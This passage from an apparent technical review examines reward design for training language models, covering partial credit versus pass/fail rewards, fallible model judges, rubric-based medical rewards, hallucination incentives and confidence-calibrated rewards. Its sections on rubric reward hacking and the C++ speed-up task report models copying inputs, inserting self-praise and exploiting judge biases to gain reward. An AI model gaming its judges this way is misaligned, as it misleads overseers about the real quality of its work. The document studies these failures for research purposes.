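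Partial credit can also fail to get an agent learning when it rarely succeeds. The TailRL experiments trained small models to solve 17-by-17-cell mazes written as text. Half of the reward depended on how close the path ended to the goal. The other half was given only for reaching the goal, and it shrank if the route was longer than necessary. A path that stopped one step short of a goal 40 steps away earned about 0.49, a route to the goal twice as long as necessary earned 0.75, and a shortest path earned 1.

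The researchers varied the amount of training before reinforcement learning, so the starting models found a shortest path in roughly 0.01% to 1% of attempts. GRPO, RLOO and TailRL all learned well when they started from the better models. GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably when they started from the worst, even though they received partial credit for every legal path that made progress. Their outputs lost variety within a few hundred steps, and their paths stayed about as long as before. TailRL kept more variety and gradually produced longer paths, which an agent needs to reach a distant goal.

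TailRL also needed successes to appear. With a starting success rate of 0.024%, it made almost no progress in groups of 4 rollouts but learned in groups of 16. Even in groups of 16, only about one group in 260 contained a shortest path at the start, on average. The many imperfect paths that scored higher than others in their group probably helped, since TailRL gives the best rollout in each group the most credit even if it scores below 1.

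### A speed reward that taught copying

In the same paper, a graded reward led two standard methods to a useless solution. A 1.7-billion-parameter language model had to rewrite slow C++ programs to run faster. The reward was 0 if the new program failed any test. Otherwise it was the speed-up, so a program that ran three times as fast got 3, and an exact copy of the input got 1. The programs were timed on a simulated processor, which removed random variation in timing.

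Before training, 74.4% of the model's programs were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster than the input, and 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO soon taught the model to copy the input program. More than 98% of its programs passed the tests, and its average reward settled just below 1. The fastest of 1,024 programs sampled for each test problem had an average speed-up of 0.98 with GRPO and 0.96 with RLOO.

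The model trained with TailRL reached a higher average reward, 2.92, so copying was not the best policy even by that measure. But copying was much easier to find. If every problem had the average starting rates, about 99% of groups of 16 would contain a correct program that was no faster, but only 29% would contain a faster one. Training on most groups therefore favored copying over writing a wrong program. As copying became more common, the model attempted fewer rewrites and had fewer chances to discover good ones. The theorem by Huang and colleagues describes a similar loss, in which an adequate answer displaces a better one.

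With TailRL, the model kept generating risky rewrites. It produced more wrong programs than the copying models, but on average the fastest of 1,024 samples ran 7.7 times as fast as the input. These results come from three training runs per method. A programmer who can run the tests loses little by discarding wrong programs, but someone who deploys the first output unchecked would be better off with a copy of the input.

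In this task, where the designer sets the pass mark matters more than whether there is one. A pass mark for correctness alone would not have helped, since a copy passes. Requiring the program to be correct and at least 10% faster would have left copying unrewarded. But the agent would then have started with a success rate of at most 2.1%, and it would have had no reason to make a program five times as fast rather than 10% faster.

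### Winning by half a point in Go

AlphaZero's reward ignores the margin of victory, so in Go a win by half a point earns the same reward as a win by 50. Programs trained this way tend to give away points when they are ahead. If two moves lead to an almost certain win, the program values them nearly equally, even if one is worth ten points more. When the program is far behind, all its moves have nearly the same low value, and it may choose among them almost arbitrarily.

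This isn't a defect in a tournament, because only the result counts. But it matters to a player who wants to learn from the program's moves or know how large a lead is. It also matters in handicap games, where the stronger side starts so far behind that a win-or-loss reward gives little guidance early on.

Rewarding a program for its margin of victory can make it win less often. Suppose a program has three possible moves. One safe move always wins by 2 points, and another always wins by 10. The third is a gamble that wins by 30 points with probability 0.7 and loses by 10 with probability 0.3, so its average margin is 18.

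| Move | Win or loss (1 or −1) | Average margin | Win or loss plus a bounded bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins by 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Wins by 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.08 |
| Gamble | 0.4 | 18 | 0.54 |

A program that maximises the margin takes the gamble and loses three games in ten that it could have won. If it is rewarded only for the result, it avoids the gamble but has no basis for choosing between the safe moves.

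The last column uses a compromise from KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). KataGo adds a score bonus of the form

c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

where x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin the program currently expects, and b is the width of the board. The table assumes c = 0.5, x₀ = 5 and b = 19. The arctangent flattens out for large margins, so the bonus always lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and cannot make a certain loss look better than a certain win. A few points near the expected result change it most. KataGo therefore has a reason to keep its points in a game it is already winning, and little reason to risk the game for a huge margin.

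KataGo also trains its network to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board. These targets give the network graded information about every game while winning remains the main goal, and Wu found that they made learning considerably more efficient.

SAI, a program that Morandin, Amato and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses several pass marks instead. In Go, White receives extra points, called komi, to compensate for moving second. Changing the komi changes the margin a player needs on the board. SAI's network estimates the probability of winning for every possible number of extra points x with a single curve:

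probability of winning = sigmoid(β(α + x))

The number α estimates the player's lead in points, and β describes how quickly extra points would change the outcome. A program that is comfortably ahead can evaluate moves as if it had to win by more, so it can again distinguish a move that keeps ten points from one that gives them away. Like p(τ) in TailRL, the curve gives a success probability for each standard, not only the official one. In later work on a 9 by 9 board, SAI could aim for high scores and recover from severe disadvantages against weak opponents.

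### Choosing one threshold or several

A cut does least harm where the task has a natural boundary. A scanned page is either upright or not, and a wrong orientation is no better for being closer to upright. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to use simple image tools and gave it a binary reward for correcting a page's orientation. For drawing a line at the right place on a chart, they used a graded reward that falls steadily from 1 at the correct position to 0 at a distance of a quarter of the image. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide, a vertical line 50 pixels off earns 0.8. Lines 300 and 900 pixels off both earn 0, so this reward also has a cut, but it affects only very poor attempts.

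In the reward for zooming in, Dong and colleagues gave each missing pixel of the target ten times the weight of a surplus one. A crop that is too tight may lose the object the model is looking for, whereas one that is too generous only includes some background. A crop that contains the whole target but covers four times its area scores 0.87, while one that covers exactly half of the target and nothing else scores 0.67. With equal weights, the generous crop would score only 0.4 and rank below the tight one. The designer of a graded reward has to decide how bad each kind of error is, whereas with a pass mark that decision is implicit in the choice of threshold.

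Even when a task has a real boundary between success and failure, the designer can use a reward that measures the distance to it. A click either opens the menu or doesn't, yet Tang and colleagues' model did better on that test after learning from graded misses. If the designer worries that the agent will settle for near misses, the reward can score every success above every failure. Lian and colleagues' reward gives a hit at least 1 and a miss 0, so the bonus above 1 only ranks hits against each other.

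Where there is no natural boundary and the designer still wants a pass/fail reward, a threshold near the middle of the agent's current scores gives the most information per rollout. Once the agent passes it reliably, however, there is little left to learn. A stricter threshold stays useful for longer, provided the agent meets it often enough at the start. The designer can score a few hundred rollouts from the starting policy to see how often it would pass at each candidate threshold, begin with one that a reasonable share of rollouts pass, and raise it as the agent improves. Similarly, Salimans and Chen moved their agent's starting point back once 20% of its rollouts succeeded.

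Using several thresholds brings the reward closer to a graded one. If overlaps above 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 each earn a third of a point, a box with an overlap of 0.6 earns 0.33 and one with 0.95 earns 1. An agent that has mastered the first threshold still has two to work towards. The expected reward is the average of the three success rates, and with many evenly spaced thresholds it approaches the average overlap. The designer can also weight the thresholds unequally. The TailRL paper proves that, for its method, any such weighting is equivalent to stretching some parts of the reward scale and compressing others, so a designer who cares most about the step from good to excellent can stretch that part.

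## Experiments on tasks that call for judgement

A program cannot measure the quality of medical advice, an essay or a research summary the way it can measure the overlap between two boxes or the distance from a click to a button. Such work has to meet several criteria, competent people disagree about how well it meets them, and the right standard depends on the situation.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its medical training data. A 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications. An answer that recommends 780 is therefore wrong even though its arithmetic is correct. A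 program could check whether an answer contains the number 150, but not whether the answer explains the danger clearly.

Readers also look for different things in an answer. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract about 1.2 million specific points from people's written feedback on model answers, such as whether some code was readable. They kept a point only if every other reviewer of that answer had made a similar one. This filter was deliberately strict, and fewer than one in ten points passed it. The researchers also note that on some internet forums the most popular reply is the funniest, while on a mathematics forum it is usually the correct one. A user's thumbs up likewise doesn't show which quality the user liked.

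A reward for such tasks therefore needs a judge. In most of these experiments the judge is a language model, and it makes mistakes.

### What a fallible judge does to the reward

Suppose a share p of a policy's answers are good. The judge accepts a bad answer with probability f, the false-positive rate, and rejects a good one with probability g, the false-negative rate. The mean reward is then

(1 − g)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − f − g)p

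With f = 0.1 and g = 0.3, the mean reward is 0.1 + 0.6p. A policy that never succeeds earns 0.1 on average, and one that always succeeds earns 0.7. Raising the success rate by ten percentage points raises the mean reward by 0.06 instead of 0.10.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that the constant f does not affect the average update, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. The average update still depends on the multiplier 1 − f − g, which statisticians call Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that this index determines the direction of the average update in group-based methods and partly determines its size. When the index is zero, the verdicts contain no information about quality, and when it is negative, training makes bad answers more probable.

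The same judge, with a multiplier of 0.6, does more damage when success is rare. The last column below compares how many verdicts an observer needs to estimate p with a given precision.

| Success rate p | Mean reward | Share of rewarded answers that are good | Verdicts needed, relative to a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 88% | 2.7 times |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 44% | 4.1 times |
| 0.01 | 0.106 | 7% | 27 times |

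At p = 0.01, more than 90% of rewards go to bad answers. The average update still makes good answers more likely, because each good answer is seven times as likely to earn a reward as a bad one.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this prediction on code, using test suites that accepted some wrong programs but still separated right from wrong on average. In three model families, training did not make the wrongly accepted programs more common on average. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, and those cases clustered on particular tasks.

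The formula assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is good. Suppose instead that one bad answer in 20 praises itself, that the judge always accepts self-praise, and that it accepts about 5% of the other bad answers. The overall false-positive rate is still 0.1, but a self-praising bad answer earns 1, while an ordinary good answer earns 0.7 on average. Training therefore makes self-praise more common, which raises the false-positive rate, and a policy that writes only self-praising bad answers earns the maximum reward. Sampling more rollouts doesn't correct a systematic error like this one, as it would random errors, and makes the policy more likely to find it.

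### When a verifier rejects good answers

Judges make mistakes even in mathematics, where a correct answer can take many forms. According to Cai and colleagues, rule-based checkers often reject correct answers, and language-model judges often accept wrong ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared several verifiers on 750 answers to problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. One verifier was a reward model, a network trained to score answers, set to accept any answer that scored above a threshold. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

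| Verifier | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | 1 − f − g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule-based checker | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Best rule-based checker | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| General-purpose checking library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Language model trained to verify | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| Reward model, low threshold | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Reward model, high threshold | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

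One of the two checkers at the top preserves seven times as much signal as the other, although both almost never accept a wrong answer. A designer who looked only at false positives would think them equally good.

HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues propose, uses the rule-based checker to sort answers into accepted and rejected, and the reward model to rank answers within each set. It rescales the scores of rejected answers to run from −α to α, and those of accepted answers from 1 − β to 1 + β. Suppose both α and β are 0.05, three rejected answers have reward-model scores of 1, 3 and 5, and two accepted answers have scores of 2 and 6. The rejected answers then get rewards of −0.05, 0 and 0.05, and the accepted answers get 0.95 and 1.05. The reward model scored two of the rejected answers above one of the accepted ones, but both accepted answers still get higher rewards than all the rejected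 ones.

If the checker rejects the whole group, the rewards still differ and the model can learn from them. But the narrow range then does little to limit the reward model's influence if training uses the standard form of GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation. This turns −0.05, 0 and 0.05 into about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so the reward model determines the update, which is as large as it would be with a wider range.

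Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems of a single kind or on a mixed set with 1,000 of each. Each cell below gives the model's average accuracy on four benchmarks with easy-to-check answers, then its average on two with hard-to-check answers. Before reinforcement learning, these averages were 48.2% and 47.1%.

| Training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
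|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4% / 54.6% | 58.3% / 57.1% | 62.0% / 66.3% |
| Hard to check | 55.1% / 53.7% | 47.4% / 54.2% | 56.8% / 56.5% |
| Mixed | 55.1% / 54.0% | 56.1% / 58.9% | 58.8% / 64.1% |

Training with only the checker on hard-to-check problems left the model slightly worse on the easy benchmarks than it was before training. HERO did best throughout, but its lead was largest when the training problems were easy to check. On hard-to-check problems, it beat training with the reward model alone by only 1.7 and 2.8 points. The method seems to need a fairly reliable checker.

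Ranking the rejected answers improved accuracy more than ranking the accepted ones. On the hard-to-check benchmarks, accuracy was 62.2% when HERO ranked neither group, 65.2% when it ranked only accepted answers, 68.4% when it ranked only rejected ones, and 73.2% when it ranked both. These figures appear to come from one of the two benchmarks, since 73.2% matches that benchmark's score in the main results. The clicking experiments gave a similar result: most of the benefit came from grading the misses. But all of HERO's tests were in mathematics, where a right answer exists even if a program fails to recognise it.

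### One verdict for many criteria

Medical advice and essays have no single right answer, so designers often list what a good answer should contain. If they require every item, success becomes rare. Suppose a rubric has 20 criteria, and an answer meets each with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A typical answer meets 16, but only 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of answers meet all 20. A GRPO group of eight would contain at least one answer that meets all 20 about 9% of the time. Even if the model met each criterion 90% of the time, only about 12% of its answers would meet them all.

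Real criteria are rarely independent, because a careful answer tends to meet many of them. If half the answers met each criterion with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.65, the average would still be 0.8, but about 18% of answers would meet all 20. An all-or-nothing verdict also makes the judge's errors add up. If the judge wrongly rejects a met criterion 5% of the time, a perfect answer passes all 20 checks only 36% of the time.

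In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) measured how rare full success was. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions about the heart from data that Gunjal and colleagues had released. A judge checked each answer against every criterion in its rubric. The researchers then used these judgements to calculate what eight reward functions would have given the same 6,000 training answers.

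A binary reward for meeting every requirement would have gone to 21 of the 6,000 answers (0.35%). The answers came in groups of six, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have had no rewarded answer and produced no update. Some of the unrewarded answers had earned 92%, 89% and 88% of the available points. Under the two graded rewards the researchers chose for training, 62.2% of answers scored above zero.

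Unlike those near misses, most answers failed the binary test by a wide margin. The simplest graded reward averaged 3.73 on what appears to be a 20-point scale, less than a fifth of the points. The researchers instructed the judge to extract a final answer from each response and compare it with the criterion as if the criterion were the correct answer, which may partly explain the failures. That format suits an exam question better than a requirement such as "mentions warning signs". The researchers also list no model trained on the binary reward, so although their figures show that the signal would have been scarce, they don't show how well such a model would have performed.

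### Scoring answers against a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to give partial credit in two ways. A language model wrote a rubric for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from, and labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged the answers. In the explicit version, it marked each item yes or no, and the reward was a weighted average of those marks. In the implicit version, it read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

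A weighted average can score a dangerous answer above a safer one. Under the paper's weights, the bicarbonate rubric has two essential items worth 1.0 each, three important ones worth 0.7 each, one optional one worth 0.3 and one pitfall worth 0.9, for a total of 5.3. An answer that recommends all 780 mEq at once can earn 2.4 points for the formula, the patient's data and the working, giving a reward of 0.45. An answer that says only "give about 150 mEq over the first four hours" earns 1.9 points for the dose and for avoiding the pitfall, giving a reward of 0.36. With an overall rating, the judge can treat the overdose as decisive.

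The main baseline used direct ratings, in which the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. In the final version of the paper, Gunjal and colleagues report relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The implicit version did better overall than the explicit one. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

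A smaller experiment helps to explain the gain. The researchers trained models on part of HealthBench and tested them on 1,000 other prompts. All rubric rewards in this experiment used a single overall rating.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
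| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer produced about two-thirds of the best rubric's advantage over a plain rating. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer to the question contains, whether through a rubric or a reference answer. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, which may favour models trained with rubrics, but this cannot explain the gain on GPQA-Diamond. In another test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

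Ahmadi and colleagues compared both versions with their own two graded rewards on 500 heart-related prompts from HealthBench. The starting model reached 36.2% accuracy, the explicit version 39.6%, the implicit version 41.2%, and their own rewards 49.8% and 50.2%. They attribute part of this lead to a bonus for questions with long rubrics, which should produce larger updates on harder questions. But the bonus cannot have this effect under GRPO as they describe it, because every answer to a question has the same number of criteria. The bonus therefore multiplies all rewards in the group by the same factor, which GRPO removes when it divides by the standard deviation.

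Longer answers may explain some of the difference. The two best models took almost 10 seconds per answer on average, compared with about 6 for those trained with the earlier rewards, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. The same judge model also scored answers in both training and testing. A clinician on the research team reviewed 56 answers from the best model and found 61% acceptable, but judged that 14% could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further advice. The model's lowest rating was for awareness of context, and its most frequent fault was failing to ask for missing information. The clinician did not review the other models, so this review cannot show whether training made the answers safer.

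### The case for narrow yes/no questions

Wang, Zeng and colleagues accept that quality has many aspects but defend yes/no judgements. People disagree about what separates a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale, and they disagree more when rating a specific quality such as concision. The researchers expect more agreement on whether an answer is concise at all. Their language model marked only 13.8% of the points it extracted from feedback as partly met. They removed these points, and a strict filter for agreement removed many more, so their data contain few of the cases on which judges differ.

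They trained a reward model to answer yes or no, given a prompt, a response and one of more than 1,000 specific questions, such as whether the information is accurate. The labels are binary, but the reward is a continuous value, log P(yes) − log P(no). Two responses that would both receive a "yes" can therefore earn different rewards. A 90% probability of "yes" gives about 2.2, and a 60% probability gives about 0.4.

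For comparison, they trained the same base model to answer one broad question, whether the response is helpful. Both benchmarks below test whether a reward model picks the better of two responses.

| Question in training | Question in testing | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many specific questions | One suited to each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |
| Many specific questions | Accuracy of information | 81.9% | 70.9% |
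| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 79.9% | 71.4% |

Narrow questions did better than the broad one, but when the researchers used the same narrow question for every category (middle row), the advantage halved on RM-Bench and disappeared on JudgeBench. Much of the benefit therefore came from choosing a suitable question for each task, which a designer would also have to do in practice.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues also used their method to train a 32-billion-parameter model. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, compared with 47.5% when they used a reward model trained on preferences between pairs of answers. But their own reward model generated written reasoning before each verdict and the other did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of yes/no questions.

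Defenders of yes/no judgements can argue that the problem is giving one verdict for the whole answer. The cardiology data support this argument with respect to how often answers earn a reward. The individual judgements were the same under every reward, but only 0.35% of answers earned a reward when every judgement had to be "yes", compared with 62.2% when the judgements were added up.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, one overall rating worked better than a sum of separate yes/no answers, which complicates the argument. That rating had ten levels, and the judge was given the criteria. A single score can evidently work, so the harm seems to come from using a single score with only two possible values. A study could settle this by training the same model on an all-or-nothing verdict, on a sum of yes/no answers, and on a sum of graded answers, but none of these studies did so.

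Rubrics can also supplement verifiable rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used exact checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found that the combination worked better than either alone.

### How models game rubrics

A rubric gives a model many small targets, and the model can learn to satisfy the judge on each without writing better answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects this by scoring answers with both the training judge and a stronger one. A training judge that is too generous by a constant amount produces a constant gap between the two scores. But if the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is exploiting the training judge.

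Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge or a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on about 92% of both. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge newly accepted and calculated what share the whole panel rejected.

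With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it did not rise, staying between 15% and 28%. Chance errors could explain part of the increase, because they make up more of the newly passed criteria once a model stops improving. The medical models' scores on HealthBench are stronger evidence. Training with the weak judge raised the score to a peak at step 200, but a quarter of the gain had disappeared by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end.

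The researchers sorted more than 53,000 undeserved credits by cause. In 36%, the judge gave credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. One criterion in the bicarbonate rubric, for example, asks for the calculation and then for the safer, adjusted dose. The overdose answer earned credit for its calculation only because the example assumed a judge that would accept that part alone. In another 35%, the judge treated something missing or merely implied as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in almost the same proportions, but about one-seventh as many.

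Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to test cause and effect. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They tested each bias in one run on medical questions and one on instruction-following. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the reward without the bonus stalled or fell.

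On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training with no planted bias. With a bonus for self-praise, it ended at 36.1%, below its starting score. It scored 44.4% with the bonus for words and 43.2% with the bonus for blessings. Natural biases are probably smaller and occur in combination, so these runs show that a model can find and exploit a bias, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

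On the instruction-following task, the model began exploiting the favoured words at about step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. Early in training, the favoured words appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, while self-praise appeared mostly in bad ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that rewarding good answers also reinforces features that tend to accompany them, which helps the model discover the bonus. This explanation fits their data, but they had only six runs.

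A better judge does not fix a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model trained with the strong judge to the original model. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Every criterion in these rubrics added points when the judge considered it met, which favours answers that include more. The judges without a rubric were also language models with their own biases, so their preference alone does not prove that the original model was better.

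Researchers have proposed several defences. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much less probable a model's rubric-guided answers become when the rubric is removed from the prompt. This gap stopped shrinking at roughly the point where the panel's scores peaked, so a designer could use it to decide when to stop training without consulting a panel. Rubric Dropout omits a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes any one criterion harder to exploit, but it cannot supply missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to find and repair faults in the rubric before training.

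## Experiments on guessing and expressed confidence

A binary reward gives a model no credit for recognising that it doesn't know. An answer with probability p of being right receives an average reward of p under a 0/1 scheme, while "I don't know" receives 0. Even a guess at a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance.

GRPO trains the model on this difference. Suppose eight rollouts on a question include four abstentions and four guesses, one of them right. The right guess gets an advantage of about 2.65 and every other rollout gets −0.38. The four guesses average +0.38, so the update favours guessing over abstaining. If all four guesses are wrong, there is no update, so the wrong guesses are not penalised.

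A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs c points, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is more than 0 only when

p > c/(1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. For a penalty of c, a designer can set the same threshold without negative rewards by giving 1 for a right answer, c/(1 + c) for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Standard GRPO treats the two schemes identically because their rewards differ only by a constant shift and a scale factor.

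### Do right/wrong tests keep models guessing?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this arithmetic helps explain why language models keep making confident false statements, or hallucinations. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They trace such errors to two stages of development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns in that text, but no pattern lets it work out a person's birthday. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that a model whose probabilities match its training text will get such facts wrong at a rate at least about equal to the share of them that appear only once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, at least about 20% of the birthdays the model gives should be wrong.

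Later training could teach the model to abstain instead. But developers choose data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They prove that guessing is the best strategy on such tests. They did not measure how benchmark scores influence developers' choices, so they cannot say how many false statements result. In RLVR, the right/wrong score affects the model more directly, because it is itself the reward.

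A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each of four models answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the model gave its first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the reported scores.

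| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, yet it lowered every model's accuracy. A developer who wanted to rise on an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. With a one-point penalty for each error, the check improved all four scores.

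Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The gain at zero came partly from a change of method, because the model chose the better of its two answers there instead of abstaining when they disagreed. Without the check, all four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. Telling a model the penalty for an error is therefore not enough to make it judge its own chances well.

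One reply to this argument is that more accurate models will stop making things up. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* answers that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. Kalai and colleagues refute the strict claim that hallucinations are inevitable by pointing out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. Few people would want such a program, so the practical issue is how many right answers a user gives up to avoid each wrong one. In the table, Gemini 3 Pro's right answers fell by 10 points and its wrong answers by 19.

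Kalai and colleagues themselves raise two objections. Users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so success under a stated rule may not carry over to ordinary use. Sorting responses into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves no place for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to learned reward models, warning that one which favours long, confident answers will push a policy towards detailed fabrications.

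### Measuring stated confidence

A model can also answer every question and state how likely each answer is to be right, leaving the user to decide whether to rely on it. The model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To compute expected calibration error, the usual measure, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, so a perfect score is zero.

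Calibration alone doesn't make confidence informative. A model that is right 60% of the time and always outputs 60% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence never helps a user tell a right answer from a wrong one.

The Brier score measures a single statement. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If the true probability of being right is p, the average Brier score is

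p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the term (q − p)² depends on what the model states, and it is smallest when q = p. A score that makes honesty the best strategy in this way is called a proper scoring rule.

### Adding confidence to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from the usual 0/1 reward. The model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and it earns

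reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A fully confident answer earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong. At zero confidence, it earns 0 either way.

The average reward for an answer is p² − (q − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence. For any answer, this is highest when the model states the true probability, which makes the average reward p². Since p² is largest for the answer most likely to be right, the best policy is both as accurate as possible and calibrated. For example, if one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 30% chance, stating those probabilities gives average rewards of 0.36 and 0.09. Claiming certainty about the better answer reduces its average reward to 0.20.

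When success is rare, the formula gives a model that accurately reports low confidence an even weaker push towards right answers than a binary 0/1 reward would. At a given confidence q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. This difference is 1 at 50% confidence, the same as with the binary reward, but only 0.02 at 1% confidence. The experiments could not reveal this problem because the main model already answered 40% of one set of test questions and 56% of the other correctly before training.

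Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on two kinds of question. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The other training set contained 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table also includes a classifier trained to predict whether the binary-trained model's answers were right. The "Other tasks" figures are averages over five or six sets of questions unlike those in training.

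| Training set and method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: binary reward and classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
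| Mathematics: binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: binary reward and classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Mathematics: reward with Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The new reward greatly reduced calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point on the kind of question used in training. Its advantage over the classifier was smaller. On mathematics the two had the same calibration error, and the classifier was better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, although it requires running a second large model.

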